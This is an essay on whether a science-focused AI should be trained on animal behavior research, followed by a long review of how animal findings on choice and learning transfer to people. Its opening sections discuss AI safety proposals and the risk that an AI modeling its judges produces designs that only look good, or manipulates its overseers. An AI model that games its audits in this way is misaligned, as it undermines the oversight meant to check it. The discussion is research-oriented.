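# What animal behavior research reveals about human psychology, and whether a science AI should learn from it

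## Why an AI kept ignorant of people raises a question about animals

Animal behavior research is the study of what animals do, and of the perception, learning and social life behind it. Some biologists and psychologists in the field want to understand animals for their own sake, while others study rats, pigeons or monkeys because they hope to learn about human beings. The second aim matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, because a few researchers there have proposed building powerful AI for science while keeping it ignorant of people, so that it would be poorly placed to manipulate them. Even papers about wasps and rats might be unsafe for such a system to read, depending on how much it could learn about people from them.

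### The case against modeling people

A human model is any part of an AI system that predicts what people think, want or do. Developers build some human models on purpose. The models in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) predict what a participant will do in a laboratory task. They learned from Psych-101, a public collection of trial-by-trial responses from published psychology experiments. *HumanLLM* (2026), which is closer to everyday life, trains language models to reproduce patterns of human thinking such as deference to authority, reciprocity and conformity. It advises against using the results in automated negotiation or political messaging. Other human models arise as a by-product. A chatbot that has learned to continue human writing has probably learned a good deal about the writers.

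In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) set out the case for building AI without human models. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its operators test it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), first on data from invented cities and then on data from stranger ones. Each time, the designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favor. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the operators should build what it designs depends on whether the AI contains a human model. If the AI has information about transit and none about its judges, a design that looks good is probably good. If it also has a model of what judges approve of, some of its designs may look good only because they fit that model.

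Bayes' rule makes the point concrete. Write G for "the design is good" and L for "the design looks good to the judges". Then

P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)].

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate designs are good and that every good one passes the audit. If one bad design in ten also passes, a design that passes has a 91% chance of being good. If the system has learned what impresses its judges, and nine bad designs in ten pass, that chance falls to 53%, even though the judges are just as careful. Kumar and Garrabrant express this through mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgment that should check them, which makes the audit less independent.

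Leaving people out doesn't entirely solve the problem. When engineers reject a flawed design, they debug the system, and over many rounds they will tend to keep whichever versions fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a model of people can optimize against its judges all the time.

They also worry about ordinary bugs. The first very capable system may differ slightly from its design, so its builders would like every nearby design to be harmless too. If a bug flips the sign of the objective, a chess program loses games, but a system that has learned human preferences might pursue whatever people least want. OpenAI had a small version of this problem while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty that kept the text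 close to ordinary language. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so while the developers slept, the model learned to write only that, in fluent English.

The argument that bears most directly on animal research concerns manipulation: changing what people choose or believe by exploiting how they learn, decide or trust, without their informed agreement. A good psychological model of the operators would help a system work out which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," Kumar and Garrabrant write. (They have further worries, such as that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, but these depend on heavier assumptions.)

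Garrabrant explained more clearly what "close" means here in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at DeepMind. The main concern was that overseers couldn't tell a helpful system from a manipulative one, more than that a helpful system would spontaneously turn manipulative. Garrabrant thought that, with enough work, people might learn to inspect a system and distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about humans. But telling whether a system was modeling its user to help or to manipulate seemed hopeless, so it would be easier to forbid all reasoning about humans than to allow only the helpful kind.

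### STEM AI, and what ignorance costs

An older version of the idea, the "behaviorist genie", takes its name from animal psychology. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes it as an AI that carries out commands and understands materials and machines, but represents minds only through an approved class of limited models. The name recalls B. F. Skinner and the behaviorists, who declined to talk about the inner workings of the mind. The precedent is slightly awkward because Skinner, who worked mostly with rats and pigeons, became very good at predicting and shaping their behavior without considering their inner lives. A ban on detailed models of minds might not have hindered him. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the same page that the concept seemed so unlikely to become relevant that it did not deserve attention while more urgent problems remained.

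Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, gave the proposal its best-known form in 2020 under the name STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then inspect the neural network's inner workings with transparency tools to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything outside those problems. "Restricted science AI" is the general term for an AI that developers train for scientific work on data chosen to leave out knowledge of people.

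Hubinger acknowledged that a model considering only its sandbox could still create other models that consider the world outside it. A system whose safety depends on not thinking about people also can't help align other AIs to people, so it might speed up dangerous technology without making anyone better at controlling it. But Hubinger thought purely technical answers could be very valuable in protein folding and nanotechnology, neither of which involves animal behavior.

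The main objection in the Garrabrant and Shah conversation was about oversight. One way to give a learning system feedback is to score only its results, such as whether a proof checks or a predicted protein structure matches the measured one. These scores can contain very little about people. The other way is to have people judge how the system reached its results, which many safety researchers want because it discourages strange or deceptive reasoning. But nobody knows a standard for good reasoning that doesn't depend on people, so the judges rely on their own habits and tastes, and the system can learn those from their judgments.

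Shah hadn't appreciated this at first but came to agree. Shah guessed that judging the process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but admitted the number was made up. For a sales or marketing system it would hardly matter, since the task already involves so much information about people. Developers who want to keep a science AI ignorant of people may therefore have to give up feedback on its thinking. The AI would then have to develop its own way of reasoning, through something like an evolutionary search, and the result might be alien and hard to inspect.

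Garrabrant thought that ignorance and human modeling posed different kinds of danger, and that both deserved study because neither route looked good, while Shah thought a workable plan was far more likely on the oversight route. Shah also thought that ignorance would protect people from a somewhat superhuman system but not from a vastly more capable one, which could learn about them quickly once it had a reason to. That last point seems right, so keeping facts out of a system's training data can at best make early systems safer.

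A more basic difficulty, which Kumar and Garrabrant concede, is that even tasks that look independent of people reveal a little about the human motives behind them. The specification for a transit system can hardly avoid describing what passengers need, and abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them. A system that picks up such traces has what Kumar and Garrabrant call an implicit human model, which nobody intended and which may go unnoticed. Leakage means knowledge of people that reaches a restricted science AI through data its developers included for another purpose.

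Leakage is hard to reconcile with another of their suggestions, that a developer should model humans very well or not at all, and should decide which at the outset. If "not at all" isn't possible, Shah's preference for a scale from 0 to 10 makes more sense, and the developer has to ask how much has leaked and of what kind. Mutual information is too crude to answer that. Humans are animals, so almost any fact about mammals also carries some information about people, but some of these facts, such as those about kidneys, are of little use for manipulation. Garrabrant agreed in the discussion that mutual information was the wrong measure, and a participant suggested counting only what a system learns about people beyond what physics and other background facts already imply.

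### What exists in 2026

No prominent general-purpose AI of 2026 follows the STEM AI recipe. The strongest systems instead learn first by imitating vast amounts of human writing and then from rewards for answers that users approve of, the usual method as described in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Many scientists use these systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Science* page free access to its frontier models for 200,000 researchers, and reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped turn an idea in particle physics into a detailed proof.

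Some models learn from measurements instead of prose. *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (Simons Foundation, 2025) describes two built by Polymathic AI, a research collaboration. AION-1 learned from more than 200 million observations of stars, quasars and galaxies, totaling about 100 terabytes. Walrus learned from 15 terabytes of data on fluids and fluidlike systems. It covers systems from exploding stars to moving bacteria, and the bacteria are about the closest it gets to behavior. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is planning a model that could be as large and flexible as a language model but would learn from physical data, according to *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe, 2026).

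These models are not STEM AI in Hubinger's sense. Their builders left out human text because they wanted better physics. Shirley Ho, who leads Polymathic AI, recalls in the Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) that the project began with doubts about whether chatbots trained on text, web images and YouTube videos had any grounding in physical reality. The models are also all narrower than the broad scientific reasoner that the safety argument concerns. Ho complains in *Building an AI Polymath* (2026) that most foundation models for science still serve a single domain or type of data.

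Developers who aim for breadth tend to bring language back in. Wang Jian, director of Zhejiang Lab in China, wants raw scientific data to be the "first-class citizen" of the lab's 021 science model, but he also wants language, code and scientific data combined in one system (Zhao, 2026, *A Science Foundation Model Is Not a "Vertical Application" of Large Language Models*). Developers could instead keep the text and remove the material about people. The closest experiments, reported in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) and *DETER* (2026), kept medical knowledge out of fairly small language models.

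Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing a "Scientist AI", which sounds like STEM AI but is a different design. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no stake in what happens as a result. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect this predictor to model other agents' planning and deception. In Bengio's earlier essay *AI Scientists*, the system reads all the scientific literature and forms theories about people's intentions. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Bengio also believes the design could keep almost all the data that developers use for today's frontier models. Its safety is supposed to come from having no goals, so it could read every paper on animal behavior and every psychology textbook. Developers need to decide what to withhold only if their design relies on ignorance for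 safety.

### Where animals come in

A model of galaxies or fluids loses almost nothing by leaving people out. Biology is harder, because developers of a restricted science AI would have to decide whether to include animals that learn, choose, cooperate and deceive. In his conversation with Shah, Garrabrant called reasoning about agents in general already scary, though less so than reasoning about humans. Shah thought that developers who restrict an AI in this way should probably exclude reasoning about agents too. A jay that hides food and comes back for it is an agent in the relevant sense.

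Several disciplines study such animals. Ethology is the biological study of animal behavior, traditionally in natural conditions. Niko Tinbergen, one of its founders, moved a ring of pine cones away from a digger wasp's nest while the wasp was out hunting, and the wasp returned to the ring instead of the nest. Comparative cognition is the experimental study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and reason. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson found in 1998 that scrub jays remember which food they hid, where, and how long ago, and stop searching for worms that have had time to rot. Animal learning research studies how experience changes behavior, usually in the laboratory. John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in 1966 that rats made ill after drinking learned to avoid the taste of the water, but not the light and noise that had accompanied it.

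Organismal biology is the much broader study of whole living organisms, including their form, physiology, evolution, ecology and behavior. In a typical study, Peter Boag and Peter Grant reported in 1981 that a drought on a Galápagos island had killed mostly smaller-beaked finches because the remaining seeds were large and hard.

These studies differ in psychological entanglement, which is how much a reader can learn about human minds from a body of scientific text or data. Entanglement is a property of the material, whereas leakage happens when a system trains on that material and picks up the knowledge. The research on finches' beaks has almost no entanglement, and the research on the wasp's pine cones has little. The jay research has more, because Clayton and Dickinson called what they found "episodic-like" memory, a term they adapted from research on how people remember events in their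 own lives, so understanding the result requires learning something about human memory. The rat research may have more still, since people who fall ill after a meal often turn against its taste too.

Knowledge of people can enter this literature in several ways. Animals and people may share a mechanism, in which case an accurate account of how a rat learns is partly an account of how a person learns. A person may take part in the experiment, as when a dog has to decide whether to follow a pointing finger, and the data then record human gestures as well as the dog's response. Researchers may also write what they think their results mean for people. A text filter could search for such statements by their wording, but removing every mention of people would still leave evidence of any shared mechanism in the rat data.

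## When a result in animals holds for people

A shared mechanism found in rat data matters only if the result also holds for people. A finding from one species transfers if it holds in another. Some findings transfer from pigeons to people, while others fail to transfer even between monkey species. Psychologists can check by testing people, but a restricted science AI would have to judge from the animal data alone.

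### Common descent and repeated evolution

People and animals can come to share a trait in two ways. In homology, both inherit it from a common ancestor, as with the bones in a human arm and a bat's wing. In analogy, the trait evolves separately in each line, usually because both faced the same problem. The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs but analogous as wings, so researchers have to specify which trait they are comparing. This also applies to behavior, since rats and people may have inherited the same dopamine-releasing cells but separately evolved a habit that depends on them.

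Homology supports a stronger inference than analogy, because descent tends to pass on the mechanism along with the behavior. If both rats and capuchin monkeys have a bias, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had it. People descend from that ancestor too, so a biologist would expect them to have the bias even before testing anyone. An inference from analogy requires that people faced the same problem as the animal and independently evolved the same solution. Scrub jays, for example, remember which food they hid and when. Whatever this memory has in common with human memory probably evolved separately, since the lines leading to birds and mammals split more than 300 million years ago.

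Biologists can misjudge which traits humans share with other animals, even when they can photograph those traits. Many psychologists came to believe that the pale white of the human eye was unique among primates and had evolved to help people follow one another's gaze. The idea drew on a survey of 88 primate species that included few individuals of each. Perea-García, Teuben and Caspar (2025), in *Look past the cooperative eye hypothesis*, review later measurements and conclude that pale eyes evolved several times among primates, including in some chimpanzee populations. Many people also have visible brown pigment in the whites of their eyes. Choice biases are even harder to compare across species, because researchers have to infer them from an animal's choices over many trials.

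### What one animal result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far an animal result should move a reader's opinion. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.3 that people show a certain bias. Suppose also that rats show it with probability 0.7 if people do, and 0.3 if people don't. Then rats turn out to show it:

P(people show it | rats show it) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5.

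One positive result has turned an unlikely bias into a coin toss. A negative result would have lowered the probability to about 0.16.

Suppose someone repeats the experiment in mice and gets the same result. Rats and mice share most of the ancestry that separates them from people, so a bias that arose only in rodents would probably show up in both. Once rats have shown the bias, mice might show it with probability 0.95 if people do and 0.90 if people don't. The mouse result would then raise the probability that people have the bias from 0.5 to only about 0.51. If mice were an independent test, it would rise to 0.7. The same result in monkeys or pigeons would add more than the mouse result, because a peculiarity of rodents couldn't explain it.

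The calculation also assumes the rats really have the bias. Suppose published studies report the bias 90% of the time when the animals have it and 40% of the time when they don't, because samples are small and journals favor positive results. A single report then raises the original 0.3 to 0.37 instead of 0.5.

### Morgan's canon and its opponents

Different processes may produce similar behavior in an animal and a person. In the 1890s, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. According to *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, Morgan was reacting to Charles Darwin and George Romanes, who relied heavily on anecdotes and held that human and animal minds differ only in degree. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* reprints a qualification Morgan added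 later, that the higher explanation is acceptable if independent evidence already shows that the animal has the higher process.

In *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, a survey of researchers in the field, over 70% agreed that Morgan's canon was important for interpreting experiments, though many of those who added comments warned against applying it blindly. But Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, lists several philosophers who think the canon gives no legitimate ground for choosing between explanations. One of them, Starzak, would replace it with the general principles that all sciences share.

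The primatologist Frans de Waal argued for a different kind of simplicity, evolutionary parsimony. If two closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that the same mental process causes the behavior in both. Otherwise, evolution must have produced the same behavior by separate routes in a short time. De Waal called the refusal to see human-like traits in animals "anthropodenial".

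Morgan's rule minimizes the mental sophistication that a scientist credits to one animal, while de Waal's minimizes the number of changes on the family tree. They conflict most sharply over apes and monkeys, and hardly at all over wasps, which are too distant from humans for de Waal's argument to have much force. Both rules set the starting probabilities in the calculation above but aren't evidence themselves, so a good experiment should be able to override them.

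Morgan's canon matters less for learning about people than its fame suggests, because people have the "lower" processes too. A scientist who explains a monkey's apparent sense of fairness as simple disappointment is still describing something people feel.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli made the best-known case for a deep break between human and animal minds in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They argued that animals can learn about things they perceive and the perceptual relations between them, but only people reason about relations in the abstract. One of their examples was the concept of "same". Pigeons and baboons can learn to tell a display of 16 identical icons from one of 16 different icons, but they do much worse when the display has only two. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli took this to mean that the animals respond to the amount of variety on the screen. They thought there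 was a similar gap between people and animals in causal reasoning, rule use and theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others).

Among the many replies published with the article, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton defended the evidence from crows and jays. Edward Wasserman, who had run many of the pigeon experiments, thought that advanced abilities grow out of simpler ones. In 2015, he, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported an experiment with two hooded crows that had learned only to match identical items. Without further training, the crows matched one pair of identical shapes to another identical pair, and a mismatched pair to another mismatched pair. In 2016, Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik reported that newly hatched ducklings that had followed a pair of matching objects preferred new pairs that also matched. These results make a complete break between humans and other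 animals harder to defend, though two crows are a small sample and some perceptual cue might still explain the ducklings' preference.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli don't deny that people share older mechanisms with other animals. On their view, findings about simple learning and impatience could hold well for people, but animal research would reveal little about how people argue or interpret one another. Someone who extrapolated from animals would then underestimate people, even with data from more species.

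### Waiting for a larger reward

Choice biases are a good test of whether animal results hold for people, because researchers have looked for the same biases in both. Delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer it takes to arrive, is one of the longest-studied. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a typical experiment, in which a rat chooses between a lever that delivers one food pellet immediately and another that delivers two after three seconds. By varying the amounts and delays, researchers can plot how quickly a reward loses value. Psychologists later adapted the method for people.

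A simple formula fits many of these choices:

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is its present value and k measures impatience. The formula is hyperbolic, meaning that value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Take someone with k = 0.2 per day who can have $50 now or $100 in 10 days. The $50 is worth 50, and the $100 is worth 100 / (1 + 2), or about 33, so this person takes the $50. Now put both rewards off by 30 days. The $50 in 30 days is worth 50 / 7, about 7.1, and the $100 in 40 days is worth 100 / 9, about 11.1. The same person now prefers to wait for the $100, but will change sides once the $50 is less than five days away.

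A chooser who discounts exponentially, by the same fraction for each day of delay, would never switch like this. Delaying both rewards by 30 days would shrink their values in the same proportion, so their order wouldn't change. *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* describes such preference reversals as common in both humans and animals. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, recounted in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, people chose healthy snacks more often for the following week than when the snacks were in front of them. The same review cites several studies that challenge the hyperbolic account of these reversals. *It will be worth it, in the end* explains that a "quasi-hyperbolic" rule, which reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate and then discounts at a steady rate, predicts the same switch,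 so a reversal doesn't prove the hyperbolic formula.

The general shape of discounting transfers fairly well from animals to people, but the numbers don't. In *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails*, rats chose the immediate and the delayed reward equally often when the delay was eight seconds. People answering questionnaires about money often say they would wait for weeks. Part of the gap comes from the tests. Rats live through every delay and eat the food, while people usually answer questions about hypothetical rewards and delays, a difference that *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* describes as fundamental. Addessi (2020) notes that when people had to sit through the delays themselves, they rarely waited more than two minutes, and that in one comparison using the same method they waited less than chimpanzees. The questionnaires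 and the rat data alone would have suggested that people are unusually patient.

People consistently discount large rewards more slowly than small ones, which psychologists call the magnitude effect, but most animal studies have not found it. *When is it worth waiting for* reports the first evidence of the effect in a nonhuman primate. The study's ten capuchins showed it when the rewards differed in amount, but not when they differed in quality.

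### Time already spent

A sunk cost is time, money or effort that can't be recovered. It shouldn't affect later decisions, but people often persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Brian Sweis, David Redish and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in 2018 that mice and rats do something similar. Air & Space Magazine's *Both Mice and Men Struggle to Abandon Their Best-Laid Plans* describes the setup. The researchers had 32 mice, and later 10 rats, fast for several hours and then forage in a maze with four feeding sites, each with its own flavor of pellet. At each site, the pitch of a tone indicated how long the wait would be, up to 30 seconds. An animal could skip the offer or enter a "wait zone", which started the countdown, and it could still leave during the countdown. People did a computer version in which they waited for videos of kittens,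 dancing, landscapes or bicycle crashes.

*Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its key comparison with two waits for the same food. In one, the animal has waited 5 of the 15 seconds it accepted. In the other, it has waited 15 of 25. Ten seconds remain in both, so an animal that considered only the future should be equally ready to leave. Yet mice, rats and people were all less likely to quit the longer they had already waited. Time spent deciding whether to accept the wait had no such effect.

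Ott, Masset and colleagues think a statistical illusion could produce this pattern (*Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, 2021). They imagine an economist who joins a long line for good coffee only when she especially wants it, and who leaves if her enthusiasm fades. Someone who looks only at the days when she has already waited a long time will find her unusually keen, and so likely to stay to the end, even though she never considers the time she has lost. Likewise, an animal in the maze that accepts a 25-second offer is probably hungrier for that flavor than one that accepts a 15-second offer. Ott and colleagues reproduced the sunk-cost pattern in a million simulated trials with an agent whose willingness to wait drifted at random and which quit when that willingness fell below the time remaining.

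Redish and colleagues ran the model again with an agent that accepted every offer. The pattern was at least as strong, so they concluded that selection at the start couldn't be its cause. They argued that it arises because the quitting threshold falls and willingness has more room to drift upward as time passes, both of which make the agent sensitive to time spent. This part of the reply isn't fully convincing, because the threshold equals the time remaining and so is the same in both ten-second cases, whatever came before. An agent that accepts every offer also quits partway through when its willingness is low, so the sorting that Ott and colleagues describe still happens, only later.

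The comparison with real animals is better evidence. When Redish and colleagues checked the model against data from 208 mice, it could match the animals' sunk-cost sensitivity only if its estimate of how strongly the time remaining affected them was wrong. In a separate experiment, the sunk-cost effect disappeared in people given a second task that drew their attention from the countdown. The effect was also concentrated in bad deals, where the remaining wait was longer than the subject would normally accept, though that difference was not statistically significant in the original human data.

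Both explanations apply to all three species, so a reader could learn from the mice that people who have waited a long time tend to keep waiting, but not why they do. The human evidence is weaker than it looks, however. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* found that in later versions of the task, only 62 of 296 people ever quit a wait they had started in their first session, leaving few decisions to analyze. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* extends the finding to two monkey species. But *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* questions whether the written scenarios psychologists use to study the bias in people all measure the same thing, so "the human sunk cost effect" may be several effects.

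### Monkeys that trade

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) looked for it in six tufted capuchins that had learned to trade metal discs for food. A monkey entered a small chamber with a budget of discs and chose which of two experimenters to buy from. When prices or budgets changed, the monkeys adjusted their purchases much as economic theory predicts a sensible shopper would.

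In the gambles that followed, as *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* describes them, one trader showed one piece of apple and added a second half the time. The other showed two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred the trader who sometimes added a piece. In a further test, one trader always showed one piece and gave one, while the other always showed two and gave one. The monkeys chose the first trader 79% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkey Business*.

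Chen and colleagues concluded that loss aversion may be innate and older than the split between capuchins and humans. The monkeys had never traded before, so they could hardly have learned the bias from earlier trading. This argument from homology relies on a fairly distant relative, since the last common ancestor of capuchins and people lived around 40 million years ago. *Nonhuman gamblers* points out that convergent evolution could also explain why people and other animals share such biases. Rats and pigeons also depart from ideal choice, but Chen and colleagues note that prospect theory, the standard account of human loss aversion, doesn't explain the way they do so.

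Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) ran three experiments with monkeys and humans and proposed that different delays in receiving the traders' food explained the capuchins' preference more simply than loss aversion did. Taking a piece away before handing over the rest can briefly delay the food, and a monkey that dislikes waiting will choose another trader. If they are right, the capuchins were showing delay discounting, and a reader who concluded from their behavior that people are loss averse would have been right about people even though the experiment measured something else.

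Later monkey studies haven't settled the matter. Two rhesus monkeys in *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses* took big risks to avoid losses and were neutral or slightly cautious about gains, roughly as prospect theory predicts. But several earlier studies had found rhesus monkeys eager to gamble for gains. People also often take a high price as a sign of quality, but *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* found no such bias in capuchins, although they otherwise seemed to understand prices.

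### Cucumbers and grapes

In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchins objected to unequal rewards. They tested five females, two at a time, and each monkey exchanged a token for food. When both got cucumber, they usually accepted it. When one got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other often refused to trade or rejected the cucumber, sometimes by throwing it at the experimenter. Brosnan and de Waal took this as evidence of inequity aversion, a dislike of receiving less than someone else.

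The same behavior could come from disappointment. A monkey that has just seen a grape may lose interest in cucumber, whoever gets the grape. To separate the two explanations, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, gathered the raw data from 23 studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. The odds of a refusal were about 29% higher when a partner did better, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3% lower to 72% higher, so the difference could have been chance. Showing a better reward had a clearer effect, raising the odds by about 67%. In trials where a better reward was on display, the estimated effect of a partner receiving it was almost exactly zero.

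This is much better evidence than any one of the original studies, but it doesn't prove that no animal cares about fairness. The first interval still includes effects large enough to be useful, especially for capuchins alone. Ritov and colleagues also had to leave out the research on dogs, which has often reported inequity aversion, because its tests didn't have a simple accept-or-refuse outcome. Brosnan (2023) maintains in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* that some other species do respond badly when a partner gets more. Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019) observed in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* that researchers disagree even about whether inequity aversion exists outside humans.

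People certainly resent getting less than others. Ritov and colleagues report that in every culture researchers have studied, children as young as four will give up a reward to avoid getting less than someone else. Disappointment plays a part in people too, and *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment in which adults turned down many unequal offers from a computer, though fewer than from a person. So someone who knew only the 2003 monkey study would have guessed correctly that people resent unequal pay, while someone who knew only the far larger 2024 analysis would probably have guessed wrong.

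Apes may still share part of the trait. In *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025) propose that human fairness developed from older expectations about how particular partners should behave. If so, apes could have these expectations without comparing what they get with what others get, and whether a fairness result transfers to people would depend on which part the researcher measured.

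### Which animals, and under what conditions

Small samples cause some of this confusion. The studies that Ritov and colleagues combined each tested between 4 and 24 animals of a given species. A study that small can easily miss a real effect, and it tends to exaggerate the size of any effect it does detect. Apes and monkeys are expensive to keep, so the same few colonies take part in study after study. Chen's six capuchins were all born in captivity, lived in one group and had already taken part in experiments on vision, tools and social behavior.

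Study animals may not represent their own species well, let alone another. In 2020, Michael Webster and Christian Rutz published a checklist of ways they can be unusual, including their upbringing, their past experience and whether they volunteered. Captive primates often choose to enter the test area, so bold or hungry animals may make up most of the sample. Human samples have the same problem. Perea-García and colleagues trace part of the mistake about human eyes to research that relied almost entirely on city dwellers of northern Eurasian descent.

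Another problem is that comparisons between apes and children usually test the two under different conditions. Typically, the child sits near a parent and watches an adult of its own species, while the ape sits behind a barrier and watches a human. The gaze-following experiment behind the cooperative eye hypothesis used a human model for both captive apes and human infants. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argued in *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* that such studies routinely confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing, age and test conditions. A child raised among people has had years of practice at reading them. If the ape does worse, the cause may be a difference between species, or only a test designed for human children.

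### Judging transfer without human data

A system that had read all the animal research on choice and nothing about people would probably guess, correctly, that people grow impatient as a reward comes near and that they keep waiting once they have waited a while. It would probably also guess, wrongly, that people discount large and small rewards at the same rate and don't particularly mind when someone else gets a better reward. The animal data alone wouldn't show which guesses were right. Better experiments wouldn't necessarily help, since the largest body of data here supports a conclusion that is wrong about people.

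The Bayesian example has the same gap. Its likelihoods, 0.7 and 0.3, are how often rats show a bias when people do and when people don't. A psychologist could estimate them by counting how many past findings transferred, but a system with no human data could not. It could work out how often results in rats hold for mice, pigeons and monkeys, and treat people as one more species. That might work reasonably well for simple learning, but it would fail wherever Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli are right that people are the exception.

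This uncertainty gives a restricted science AI only fragile protection. Once a system has narrowed human psychology down to a list of plausible biases, it needs very little more information to work out which ones people have. It would learn more from one sentence in a rat paper saying that people do the same than from studies of another dozen species.

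## Learning and reward rules that hold for rats and people

Guesses about people from animal research should be safest for simple learning, such as learning that one event predicts another or that an action brings a reward. Even Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli expect people to share this kind of learning with other animals. Psychologists have also described much of it with equations, so they can test directly whether findings carry over to people by fitting an equation developed for animals to human behavior and checking its predictions.

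### Classical and operant conditioning

Classical conditioning is learning that one event signals another. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov started a metronome shortly before feeding a dog, and after enough repetitions the dog salivated at the ticking alone. The dog got the food whatever it did. People learn this way too. Someone who hears a tone just before a puff of air hits the eye soon blinks at the tone, as a rabbit does.

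In operant conditioning, the animal's own action produces the reward. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike put hungry cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or stepped on a lever, and found that they got out faster with practice. He concluded that actions with satisfying results become more likely, which he called the law of effect. Skinner later built a chamber in which a rat could press a lever whenever it liked, for hours. Psychologists call this free-operant behavior, and it lets them measure how fast an animal works as well as what it chooses.

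### Learning from surprise

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an equation for how an association grows. On each trial, the learner's expectation moves part of the way toward what actually happened:

V(new) = V + α(λ − V).

V is how strongly the learner expects the outcome, λ is the most that the outcome can support, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, or surprise. (The original version splits α into two numbers, one for the signal and one for the outcome.) With a learning rate of 0.2, a maximum of 1 and no expectation at the start, the first three trials go:

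- Trial 1: 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2
- Trial 2: 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36
- Trial 3: 0.36 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.488

Each step is smaller than the one before because less surprise remains. If the food then stops coming, λ drops to 0 and the next trial lowers V to about 0.39.

When several signals appear together, the learner compares the outcome with the sum of what each signal predicts. Suppose a noise already predicts a shock perfectly, and an experimenter adds a light. The shock is no surprise, so the equation predicts that the animal will learn nothing about the light. Leon Kamin reported this effect, called blocking, in rats in the late 1960s. In 1984, Anthony Dickinson, David Shanks and John Evenden found something similar in people who played a video game and judged whether their shells were destroying tanks. But blocking is less dependable than textbooks suggest. In 2016, Elisa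 Maes and colleagues described 15 failed attempts to produce it in rodents.

The equation has other known gaps. A response that has died out often returns after a rest, although nothing has happened to raise V. People can also learn without trials. Someone who has learned to fear a tone usually calms down quickly on hearing that the experimenter has disconnected the electrodes, while a rat has to learn this from experience.

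### Paying by the press or by the clock

A reinforcement schedule is the rule for which responses earn a reward. Ratio schedules give a reward after a certain number of responses, such as ten presses. Interval schedules reward the first response after some time has passed. In both kinds, the required number or time can be fixed or can vary unpredictably around an average.

On a ratio schedule, a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as many pellets, but on an interval schedule, pressing faster earns very little extra. If a pellet becomes available after 60 seconds on average, a rat that presses about every 6 seconds earns about 55 pellets an hour, and pressing six times as fast raises that to only about 59. So rats and pigeons respond faster on ratio schedules. Variable ratios in particular produce fast, steady responding, and are usually compared to slot machines in humans.

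Findings about fixed intervals transfer badly to adult humans. A rat or pigeon typically pauses after each reward and then speeds up as the next one approaches. Adult humans often press steadily throughout, or wait and press once or twice at the end. Fergus Lowe and colleagues reported in 1983 that two infants behaved more like the animals. They thought adults differ because they describe the schedule to themselves and then follow their own description, which may be wrong. Two infants is a very small sample, but the explanation would also fit the fear that disappears after a brief statement from the experimenter.

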